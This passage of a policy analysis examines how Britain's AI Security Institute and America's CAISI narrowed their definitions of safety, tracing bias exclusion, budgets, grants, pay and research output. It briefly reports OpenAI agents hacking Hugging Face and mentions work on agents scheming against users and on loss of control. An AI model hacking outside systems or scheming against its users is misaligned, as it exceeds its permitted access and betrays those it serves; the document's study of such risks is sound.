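The announcement therefore brought AISI's stated definition of safety closer to the one it used in practice. The loss to research on bias may have been small, but MPs and campaigners could no longer point to a promise that the institute would test for bias.

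Kyle's letter gives two reasons for the change: public expectations and "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. The second is a good reason to do more security work, but it doesn't explain why the government needed to exclude bias from the institute's work, unless AISI was short of staff or money, and Kyle did not say it was.

The mention of freedom of speech is harder to explain, because AISI had no role in it under any of the four priorities of 2023. American politics is one possible explanation. Days before the Munich speech, both countries had declined to sign an international declaration at the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that growth should come before safety regulation. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* quotes Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer,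 as worrying that people would come to see AI safety as censorship. A British minister who wanted to work with Washington had reason to make clear that AISI did not police speech, though nobody has shown that this was Kyle's motive.

### The critics and the government's reply

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the exclusion of bias and, UKAuthority reported, cited the International AI Safety Report in support. Kyle's letter cited the same Report for its warning that models themselves, as well as the people who misuse them, could become a source of danger. The Report covers both subjects, so each side could cite it in support of the scope it preferred.

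The AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the social effects of AI, had a different complaint. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was worried about AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which came as AI companies were moving into military work. AI models have security weaknesses, and adversaries might extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would clear such systems for defence use too early, and wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The press release that announced AISI's new name also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, although a separate unit of the department had negotiated the agreement.

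Some press coverage made the change sound larger than it was. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the UK had explicitly dropped disinformation as well as bias. The press release does not mention disinformation. In it, Kyle spoke of protecting "democratic values" from people who would use AI against them, and a foreign disinformation campaign could be one such use.

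The government replied that Kyle's department dealt with bias elsewhere. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports new ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance aims to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Both could help with the employer's hiring tool, but it is not obvious that either covers bias in a new frontier model before its release, because testing for that depends on cooperation from the company that built the model. AISI had such cooperation, and Kyle did not say whether the other programmes would get it.

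Sestito doubted that officials could separate the subjects so neatly. He told Axios that treating one problem as "just on the bias side" and another as a matter of content could quickly get out of control. But he thought government action so far had not been very effective, so a new name might make little difference to regulation.

### Washington drops "safety"

The American institute nearly disappeared before it was renamed. In February 2025, Meyer reported, the Trump administration was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST, which housed the institute. Most of the institute's staff were new, so they were easy to dismiss. Its defenders chose arguments that the administration might accept. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called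 the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which also campaigns on discrimination, said that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. His main reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute never had the power to limit them, since it wrote voluntary guidance and tested models by agreement with the companies. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick also promised that AI systems would meet national security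 standards.

Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks:

- develop guidance on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security
- assess American and foreign AI systems and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws and hostile foreign influence in adversaries' systems, such as hidden backdoors
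- coordinate testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

The first, second and fifth tasks continued earlier work. In August 2024, NIST had described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems (NIST, 2024). The sixth was a new kind of task because it made a body that tests companies' models responsible for defending those companies against foreign rules, presumably including the EU's.

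The tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can show that a model helps a beginner culture a pathogen, but they would find it much harder to show that a future model might escape human control. The word "demonstrable" therefore seems to give less weight to loss of control, a central worry of the AI safety community. Lutnick also did not list bias in hiring, although it is easy to demonstrate.

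### Which experts NIST asked for

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, and its invitations to join list the kinds of expertise it wants. The original notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists 17. By October 2026, NIST's published list had 11, and "Super Intelligence" had replaced "AI" in most of those that had contained it.

| Change | Kinds of expertise |
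|---|---|
| Dropped | AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; AI fairness; socio-technical methodologies; AI red teaming; human-AI teaming and interaction |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |
| Kept | Data; measurement; governance; system design; deployment; testing and evaluation; explainability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |

The AI ethics community lost its most familiar terms, but the AI safety community also lost some, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is a standard way to find out whether a model will help with a weapon. Safety researchers can still apply under headings such as testing and evaluation. Specialists in discrimination have fewer headings to choose from, though governance and psychometrics (the measurement of human abilities and traits, which employers use in recruitment tests) might fit.

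Members also contribute models and data. In 2023 these were meant to support "safe and trustworthy" systems under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing harm from AI. In 2026 they were meant to support the development of super intelligence systems.

The deletions probably began in March 2025, before the institute changed its name. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) relies on a *Wired* report that NIST had sent the institute's partners a revised agreement, which removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills expected of members and told scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in models' outputs. NIST's own pages confirm that the terms were gone by October 2026, but don't show when they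 were removed.

The word "bias" therefore stayed but changed meaning. In the January 2025 executive order that the new wording echoed, it meant a political slant that developers build into a system. Smith, who founded a responsible AI initiative at Berkeley, used it for systems that work worse for some people than for others. Smith and colleagues had compared how ChatGPT replied to ten varieties of English. When users wrote in varieties other than standard American or British English, the replies showed 9% less comprehension and 25% more demeaning content. In a separate study of image generators, women made up 16% of the financial analysts pictured, compared with 43.9% of financial analysts in the United States.

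Smith argued that calling such research ideological is itself ideological. The figures support the narrower point that researchers can measure unequal performance without taking a political position. Researchers can also measure political slant, and an agency could study both.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a similar change to the Risk Management Framework. It said NIST should remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (ETO's copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Part of the recommendation therefore had nothing to remove, which suggests that it was meant partly as a signal. The rest would take effect only if NIST published a revised framework.

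### Whether the work changed

The institutes' work has changed less than their names. The US institute was already testing for national security before President Trump returned to office. In November 2024 it set up a task force with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattack, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities among the task force's subjects. The task force continued after the renaming, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

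According to NIST, CAISI's later work includes tests of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Comparing foreign systems was one of the new tasks Lutnick gave CAISI, so the definition probably did change this part of its work. But CAISI also arranged to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy, and NIST published a report on monitoring AI systems after release. Such monitoring could reveal harms that a test before release would miss, such as unfair rejections by a hiring tool.

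The consortium is harder to assess. In 2023 NIST promised that its work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, either before or after the change of government. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the members did before 2025 with what they did afterwards.

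The 2023 notice gave the consortium nine tasks, including one on "the intersection of society and technology" and how people make sense of AI in different settings. On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and gave it six task groups. One is restarting earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another will develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The other four cover testing standards, evaluation methods, documentation, and the limitations of generative AI. No group is dedicated to the 2023 task on society, though the one on risks and impacts could take up some of it.

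The group on limitations has "Bias Effects" in its name and will work on misinformation and leaks of sensitive information. It is partnered with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. The renamed consortium therefore continues research on bias and misinformation, but for analysts who need accurate answers. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool would benefit only if the methods also applied to such tools.

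The consortium's focus areas also still cover other present harms. PolicyRisk's summary of the May notice, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), lists privacy engineering, ways to authenticate digital content, and monitoring after release.

Under its "security" remit, AISI's research also reached beyond weapons, hacking and crime after 2025. The clearest example is its researchers' study of persuasion in *Science*. But persuasion is easier than bias to justify as a security subject, because a hostile government could use a persuasive chatbot to interfere in an election. The study is therefore poor evidence that work on bias continued. A study of discrimination by frontier models, following up AISI's early case study on bias, would be much better evidence that AISI's work had not changed.

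Despite Kyle's assurance that the work would stay the same, AISI also gained a criminal misuse team. Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. One of the criminal misuse team's first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, a present harm to individual victims. The 2025 definition thus widened AISI's work on some present harms and excluded others.

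### Both institutes by December 2026

By late 2026, AISI's most prominent subject was loss of control, which the Munich press release had left out. In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's two directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They called it highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. Burnham cited the letter to MPs and added that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

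According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the letter also included AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months means almost threefold growth in a year, compared with more than fivefold for doubling every five months. The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported, and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

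These findings concern cyberattack and control, two subjects that AISI had tested from the beginning. Burnham's response extended AISI's remit to diplomacy. The Prime Minister's Office announced that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami and offer companies independent evaluations of their models. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The government's main aim for AI once again included the word "safety", which ministers had removed from the institute's name. Burnham credited Rishi Sunak with founding the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had called the AI Safety Institute.

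Burnham set out four principles for an agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. None is explicitly about discrimination, although the fourth is vague enough to include it.

AISI still has no power to make a company cooperate. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Independent checks like those Burnham proposed would need some way to deal with companies withholding evidence, and even a broad definition of safety doesn't provide one.

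In the United States, the testing centre, now called CAISSI, still has a remit of voluntary testing and standards. On 4 October President Trump announced a separate task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Choosing an intelligence chief fits the emphasis on national security in Lutnick's statement. It also puts a major part of the government's work on AI under an official whose agencies publish little, so outsiders may find it harder to learn which risks that work covers.

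The international network of institutes also changed its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes methods that all the members share without specifying which harms they measure, so a member whose government dislikes the word "safety" can stay in. It may work better as a boundary object than the old name, but it makes the network's purpose less clear to the public.

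### The signs of boundary-work

On the three signs of boundary-work, the announcements and official texts of 2025 and 2026 support different verdicts for the two countries.

| Sign | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| The description changes with the audience or rival | Met | Partly met |
| Resources move, and nobody makes up the loss | Cannot be judged from the announcements | Cannot be judged from the announcements |
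| Excluded claimants lose standing | Not met | Partly met |

Kyle's accounts show the first sign. He left danger from the models themselves out of the Munich press release but included it in both texts for Parliament ten days later. He presented the exclusion of bias as a decision in one text and as a long-standing fact in another. There may be an innocent explanation, that he added points in reply to criticism during those ten days, but the description would still have changed because of who was listening.

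The American description changed mainly because a new government brought a new policy. Officials in 2023 wanted the consortium to bring together agencies, companies and "impacted communities" (NIST, 2023), while officials in 2025 wanted a contact point for industry. Each government was fairly consistent about its own policy, but the sign is partly met because the Biden administration had described the institute in two ways. It stressed trustworthiness and community involvement when it invited members to the consortium, and military and nuclear risks when it announced the task force a year later.

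British specialists in bias did not lose official standing through the renaming itself. Kyle said their subject belonged to other programmes in the same department, and he did not question their competence, so the change is hard to distinguish from a division of labour.

The American case is closer to exclusion, because NIST stopped asking for expertise in fairness and the White House wanted related terms removed from official guidance. But existing members did not have to reapply, so fairness specialists who had joined under the old list could stay if they signed an amended agreement. The name of the safety specialists' own field was deleted at the same time, which doesn't fit the claim that the safety community used the state to push out the ethics community. Security specialists and industry gained more clearly than either community.

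Joining the consortium also became less useful as a source of public standing. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their role only in a fixed paragraph written by NIST, and must clear opinion pieces with the agency before publishing them. These rules apply to every member, but they may still affect which experts join, because a campaign group that wants to criticise federal AI policy has more reason to stay out than a software company does.

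There is less evidence about resources. Kyle named two programmes that would handle bias but promised them no additional money or staff, and Lutnick's statement gave no figures for CAISI. If the British government was only dividing up the work, spending on bias across Kyle's department should have held steady after February 2025. If it fell, the ministers' reply to the Ada Lovelace Institute would be much less convincing.

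## What happened to money and jobs

Budgets, grants and job adverts are the best evidence of what changed when British ministers dropped bias from AISI's work in February 2025. AISI's grant calls changed within three weeks, but its core budget hardly moved for more than a year, then rose sharply in October 2026. Spending on present harms is divided among so many bodies that it is hard to tell whether it rose or fell.

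### AISI's budget

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had £66 million per financial year in mid-2026, according to its *About* page. It received £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The technology department, DSIT (2026), described this funding in its annual report as "continued investment" for the four years from April 2026.

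Split evenly, the £240 million would give AISI £60 million a year, slightly less than £66 million before accounting for inflation. The two figures may not cover the same things, since the £240 million comes from the department's research budget and AISI may have had other money for running costs. But there is no sign of a large increase in the first settlement after ministers redefined the institute.

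HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026. The government did not say how many years the funding would cover. The money would raise AISI's budget by half if spread over four years, or double it if spread over two. The same package included £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. It also included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, a harm many people already worry about but AISI does not cover.

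Headline totals for this Budget are larger, but they combine AISI's money with a good deal of industrial support that has little to do with safety, such as £60 million for a government fund that invests in British AI companies. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the sum for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million.

Even with its new money, AISI accounts for a small part of public research. The £240 million was about 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion research and development budget for the same four years. AISI's spending will be harder to follow because the Burnham government disbanded DSIT in July 2026 and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, so later figures will probably appear in different accounts. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the replacement department to need a year to settle, and called 12 months "an eternity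 in AI".

An institute's name is a poor guide to its funding. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which kept the word "safety" that Britain dropped, has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. The British institute has about 120 million Australian dollars every year, roughly 16 times Australia's yearly average. Britain's economy is larger than Australia's, but by a much smaller factor.

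### What AISI's grants were for

AISI's grants are better evidence of a definition's effect, because officials have to write down which research qualifies. AISI has run three programmes, and their subjects narrowed over time.

In May 2024 the UK government announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research on systemic AI safety (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). Systemic safety means protecting society and its infrastructure as AI spreads, rather than making the models themselves safer. The AI Safety Institute's guidance for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), covered "present and future risks", called the scope "deliberately broad", and listed the economy, education, the media, law and health among the areas at risk. But projects had to study how society was vulnerable to frontier AI over the next two to five years. A study of hiring tools built on a frontier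 model could have qualified, but a study of older recruitment software probably could not.

More than 300 groups applied for funding from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Strengthening AI resilience* explains that over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed the 82, and AISI chose 20. Each could receive up to £200,000, for a maximum of £4 million across the round. AISI named seven themes but didn't give amounts for each. The table sorts the 20 project titles under those themes, though a few could fit under more than one.

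| Theme | Projects | Maximum funding |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes fields, such as healthcare, law and transport | 7 | £1.4 million |
| Workers and local government | 3 | £600,000 |
| Security of AI infrastructure | 3 | £600,000 |
| Privacy | 2 | £400,000 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | £400,000 |
| How AI agents interact | 2 | £400,000 |
| How AI systems make choices | 1 | £200,000 |

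Several of these projects concern harms that AI already causes or could easily cause now. One studies AI models that can work out where somebody took a photograph, and another looks at the privacy problems of AI in wearable devices. None of the 20 titles mentions discrimination. AISI may have turned down proposals on the subject or received no good ones.

AISI announced the awards under its new name, after ministers had narrowed its scope, and still went ahead with projects on privacy and misinformation. These projects don't show what the new definition would have allowed, because researchers wrote their proposals for the 2024 call and reviewers finished shortlisting by December 2024.

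The Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025, was the first programme to start under the new definition. Its four priorities, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund*, were safeguards against misuse, ways of controlling AI systems, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. The UK government wanted applicants with "clear, tangible security solutions", and grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, research should match the institute's remit, which by then excluded bias, although the institute also welcomed other topics relevant to safe and secure AI.

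AISI's own researchers also had more say in the Challenge Fund than in the systemic programme, where research councils organised an outside review before AISI made its choice. In the Challenge Fund, a sponsor inside AISI worked with each shortlisted applicant to finish the proposal. That probably made the research more useful to AISI and less likely to go beyond subjects its staff already knew.

The third programme, the Alignment Project, was much larger. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million for 60 projects by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average of £450,000 per project is more than twice the maximum grant in either earlier programme. AISI chose the 60 projects from more than 800 applications.

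Despite its narrow subject, the fund supported people from outside the AI safety community. Its grantees include mathematicians, cognitive scientists, and the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI. The fund's scope restricted what applicants could study more than which disciplines they could come from. A specialist in discrimination law would have had to find a question about alignment, which is harder from that field than from the economics of incentives.

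Even the favoured subject did not get steady funding. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for the next round of its fund, *The Alignment Project*, would open that summer. It later said on the fund's website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants.

### Public money for present harms

The closest British equivalent to these grants is an £11 million fund for AI assurance, which means independent checks on whether an AI system is reliable and does what its supplier promises. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the fund as part of a 2025 government plan to build up an industry that does these checks. Kyle had named assurance as one of two areas where his department would deal with bias. But a firm could use the fund to develop a reliability test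 that had nothing to do with bias, so only part of the £11 million can count as money for work on bias.

The table sets the main British sums side by side, with the reason each is hard to compare.

| Spending | Amount | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million | Covers staff, testing and research |
| AISI, October 2026 addition | £120 million | No period given |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | Includes private and foreign money |
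| Systemic safety grants, first round | Up to £4 million | Mixes present and future harms |
| AI assurance fund | £11 million | Only partly about bias |
| Research on AI and jobs | £10 million a year | Future and present effects together |
| Information Commissioner's Office, 2025–26 | £11 million | All data protection, not only AI; fees are extra |
| Ofcom, 2025–26 | £34 million | All communications regulation; fees are extra |

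The last two figures are DSIT's spending on the data protection and communications regulators. Both regulators also charge fees to the organisations they oversee, so DSIT's contribution is only part of their income. The figures therefore do not mean that the government spends six times as much on AISI as on protecting people's data. Most of the regulators' work also has nothing to do with AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, is not in these accounts because it is not one of DSIT's bodies.

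Research budgets also understate what the government does about present harms, because it often deals with them by changing the law. In July 2025 a minister told the UK Parliament that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), described government action on social harms, including a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. A ban needs no research programme, but it does need people to enforce it. Narayan pointed out in the same speech that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833.

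Research on bias may have lost out at the Alan Turing Institute, whose work AISI was originally meant to build on. In July 2025 the technology secretary proposed that the institute shift its focus to national security, defence and the country's own technological capability, according to a minister's answer to a question about whether the institute's other AI research would lose money (Lloyd, 2025, *Alan Turing Institute*). Five months earlier, ministers had told AISI to concentrate on security and leave bias to others, one of which was the Turing Institute.

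This weakens the claim that ministers were only dividing up the work, but it does not show that the Turing Institute cut its research on bias. In August 2026 the institute was still advertising posts in fundamental research as well as defence. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, could also have made up for any loss. It has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Its past AI projects range from detecting railway faults to analysing brain scans, and finding out how much of its money goes to research on bias would mean sorting its grants one by one.

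### The American cuts

In February 2025, the Trump administration planned dismissals at NIST that threatened the American institute because its staff were new. A specialist in biological weapons would have been as vulnerable as a specialist in bias. The administration planned these cuts before it redefined the institute as CAISI in June, so the new definition cannot have caused them.

A political priority could still have shaped both decisions, since the administration disliked the label "safety" and wanted a smaller federal workforce. Separating these two motives would require CAISI's funding and headcount for each year and a list of the federal research grants on bias and misinformation that ended early. Those grants would have to be compared with grants on other subjects at the same agencies, because a general cut would have ended some of them anyway.

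### Private money

Private donors paid for AI safety research before any government had an institute for it. If their money decided which subjects had trained researchers by 2023, it could also have influenced the official definitions, since officials tend to consult existing experts. The private money in AISI's own programmes came later and followed the official definition.

The Alignment Project's backers include companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. AISI also relies on OpenAI for access to the company's models. A company that supplies both money and access could in principle influence which research AISI supports.

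AISI disclosed the contribution, whereas the toxicology editors of 2013 had failed to disclose their industry ties. It said that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The fund's subject is not obviously convenient for OpenAI, since alignment research may reveal that the company's models are hard to control. But alignment research is also useful to a company that wants its products to follow instructions, and it creates no legal claims against the company, while research showing that a model discriminates against job applicants might.

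The field is small, and some people have several roles in it. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is also on AISI's advisory board. This overlap may exist only because few people are qualified to do or judge this research.

Industry also has its own fund. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, describes 11 awards worth more than $5 million in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content such as AI-generated images. The first three closely match the priorities of AISI and the American laws on catastrophic risk. Synthetic content is already a problem, so private funders have not ignored present harms entirely.

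### Pay and recruitment

AISI can pay its technical staff far more than most civil servants of similar rank. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to an advert on the recruitment site Greenhouse. The total combines an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance". IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* gives the split for one research post.

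| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is larger than the salary. In another copy of the advert, *Strategic Awareness*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) explained that the post falls outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff because it needs "in-depth technical expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness, and advanced AI architectures". The working definition of safety therefore directly affects pay. An expert in fairness could receive the allowance only by getting a post that called for expertise in frontier AI.

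As a rough comparison, the Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised research posts in August 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465 and senior ones at £57,000 to £58,482. A post in its defence directorate paid almost the same as a junior post in fundamental research. Higher pay therefore comes from AISI's special arrangements rather than from security work itself.

Competition from industry is a good reason for those arrangements. Companies pay more than AISI, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting talent anyway. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* sought someone to help set its pay so that it could recruit and keep "globally scarce talent". If AI companies competed as hard for specialists in discrimination, the government might have to offer them an allowance too.

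The AI Security Institute's requirements narrow the field further. Its *Research Director* advert asked for someone who had led research teams in industry or a university, typically with five or more years' experience in areas such as safeguards, alignment or the abilities of language models. It offered more than the usual £105,000 to £145,000 for senior technical staff, and the possibility of a temporary secondment from another employer. Some of the institute's posts also require security vetting. Basic checks usually require at least two years of recent UK residence and the highest clearance usually requires ten, according to its careers page, so some foreign experts cannot apply.

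The careers of AISI's leaders in mid-2026 followed the same pattern. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who led research, had between them run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. AISI listed no earlier posts for these leaders at discrimination or data protection regulators, or at civil rights groups. An institute that tests frontier models needs people who know how companies build them, so these appointments would make sense even if nobody had wanted to exclude anyone.

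From June to October 2026, official texts repeated the figure of more than 100 technical staff. That figure is a minimum, so it can't show whether recruitment sped up or slowed down.

The institute also creates work outside government. DSIT sought a contractor to test models' cyber and autonomous abilities for AISI (*AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that an industry of 12,500 jobs grew up around AISI and the 2023 summit, including the testing firm Apollo Research and Faculty AI. AISI cannot be responsible for all of those jobs, because Faculty and some of the other companies are older than the institute. Apollo also received one of the 11 industry grants, for tools that detect AI agents scheming against their users.

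### Three readings of the figures

A change of definition could have caused these changes in money and jobs or resulted from them, or ministers could have caused both. Each explanation predicts a different order of events.

| Explanation | What should happen | What did happen in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The definition moved the money | Budgets and grant scopes change after the definition, in the same direction | Grant scopes changed within three weeks, but the core budget stayed about level for 20 months |
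| Money and talent shaped the definition | Funders and specialists arrive first, and the definition then favours their subjects | Specialists did arrive first, but the 2025 announcement played down one of their main concerns |
| Ministers' priorities drove both | Definition and money change together, and bodies outside AISI change in the same way | The Challenge Fund opened almost at once, and the Turing Institute had to turn towards security too |

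The best evidence that the definition affected funding is AISI's change from the systemic grants to the Challenge Fund. Its first call invited research on education and the media. The next, issued after ministers had redefined the institute, focused on misuse, control, alignment and resilience. Bias researchers who relied on AISI's grants therefore had fewer openings, although nobody has shown how many were affected.

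The speed of that change, however, is also evidence that the definition didn't cause it. The Challenge Fund opened only 19 days after Kyle's speech in Munich. Officials need longer than that to agree a budget, choose priorities and write guidance, so they must have been preparing the fund while ministers were still deciding on the new name. The name and the fund look like two results of one decision. An official definition that only announces such a decision still matters, because later officials have to work within it.

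Specialists had influence before 2025. The Cabinet Office credits Leung with a leading role in establishing AISI and with helping to shape the government's approach to advanced AI. But it seems unlikely that people from the safety community wrote the 2025 definition to suit themselves, because the Munich press release left out danger from the models themselves and removed the word "safety". Companies and philanthropists put money into alignment after the announcement. Specialists' influence is more plausible for 2023, when the government chose its first priorities. Testing that would require records of who advised ministers at the time and which researchers already depended on private grants.

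Ministers' priorities best explain the timing of the changes in Britain. Within five months of the speech in Munich, the same technology secretary had redefined AISI, opened a fund for security research and asked the Turing Institute to turn towards defence. AISI's definition could not have changed the Turing Institute's work, since it applied only to AISI. A common interest in national security explains all three decisions, and would also explain the large sums for biological and cyber defence that a new government announced in October 2026.

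The UK government spent more on AISI without first changing its mandate. Before the increase, OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, an interruption that lasted 17 days. These events may explain the increase, but the official definition has more influence over how the extra money can be spent. The £120 million is for research, technical standards and testing new systems, all of which AISI already worked on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to support the wider assurance industry, which they acknowledge would take "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate".

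## What happened to published research and public attention

Critics of the official emphasis on frontier risk say that it draws researchers and the public away from harms that AI already causes. Conference papers and survey experiments can test parts of this claim. Since 2023, AI safety research has grown much faster than AI ethics research at the main AI conferences, but ethics research has kept growing. In experiments, people who read headlines about AI threatening humanity did not consistently become less worried about AI's immediate harms.

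### How Silva and Oduro counted the papers

AI researchers publish much of their work at annual peer-reviewed conferences. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten of these conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI and published 2.5% of the papers.

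Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts. They avoided keywords because "alignment", for example, can mean lining up two images as well as making an AI system do what people intend. In the first stage, a model assigned each paper to ethics, safety, the reliability of ordinary systems, or general machine learning. It kept doubtful cases as ethics or safety, which left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, a related model rated how central the concern was to each paper and recorded its topic, methods and evidence. The final set left out papers that raised safety or ethics only in passing. It had 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

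To check the sorting, Silva and Oduro used a model from a different developer to repeat both stages on samples of papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases, and on whether its concern was central in 85%. The 85% is weaker than it looks, because most papers passed that test and the models would often have agreed by chance. One author also judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's own model on 96. This check could not catch papers that both models had got wrong.

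Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 between 2020 and 2025 and stayed at about 5% to 7% of the total. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by only 69 papers. Sorting errors could easily account for that gap, but not for the eightfold rise in safety papers since 2023.

### What the safety papers study

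Interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, mainly concern the risks that dominate official mandates. Of these, 14 are about scheming and deception by models, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about controlling models and one about biological risk.

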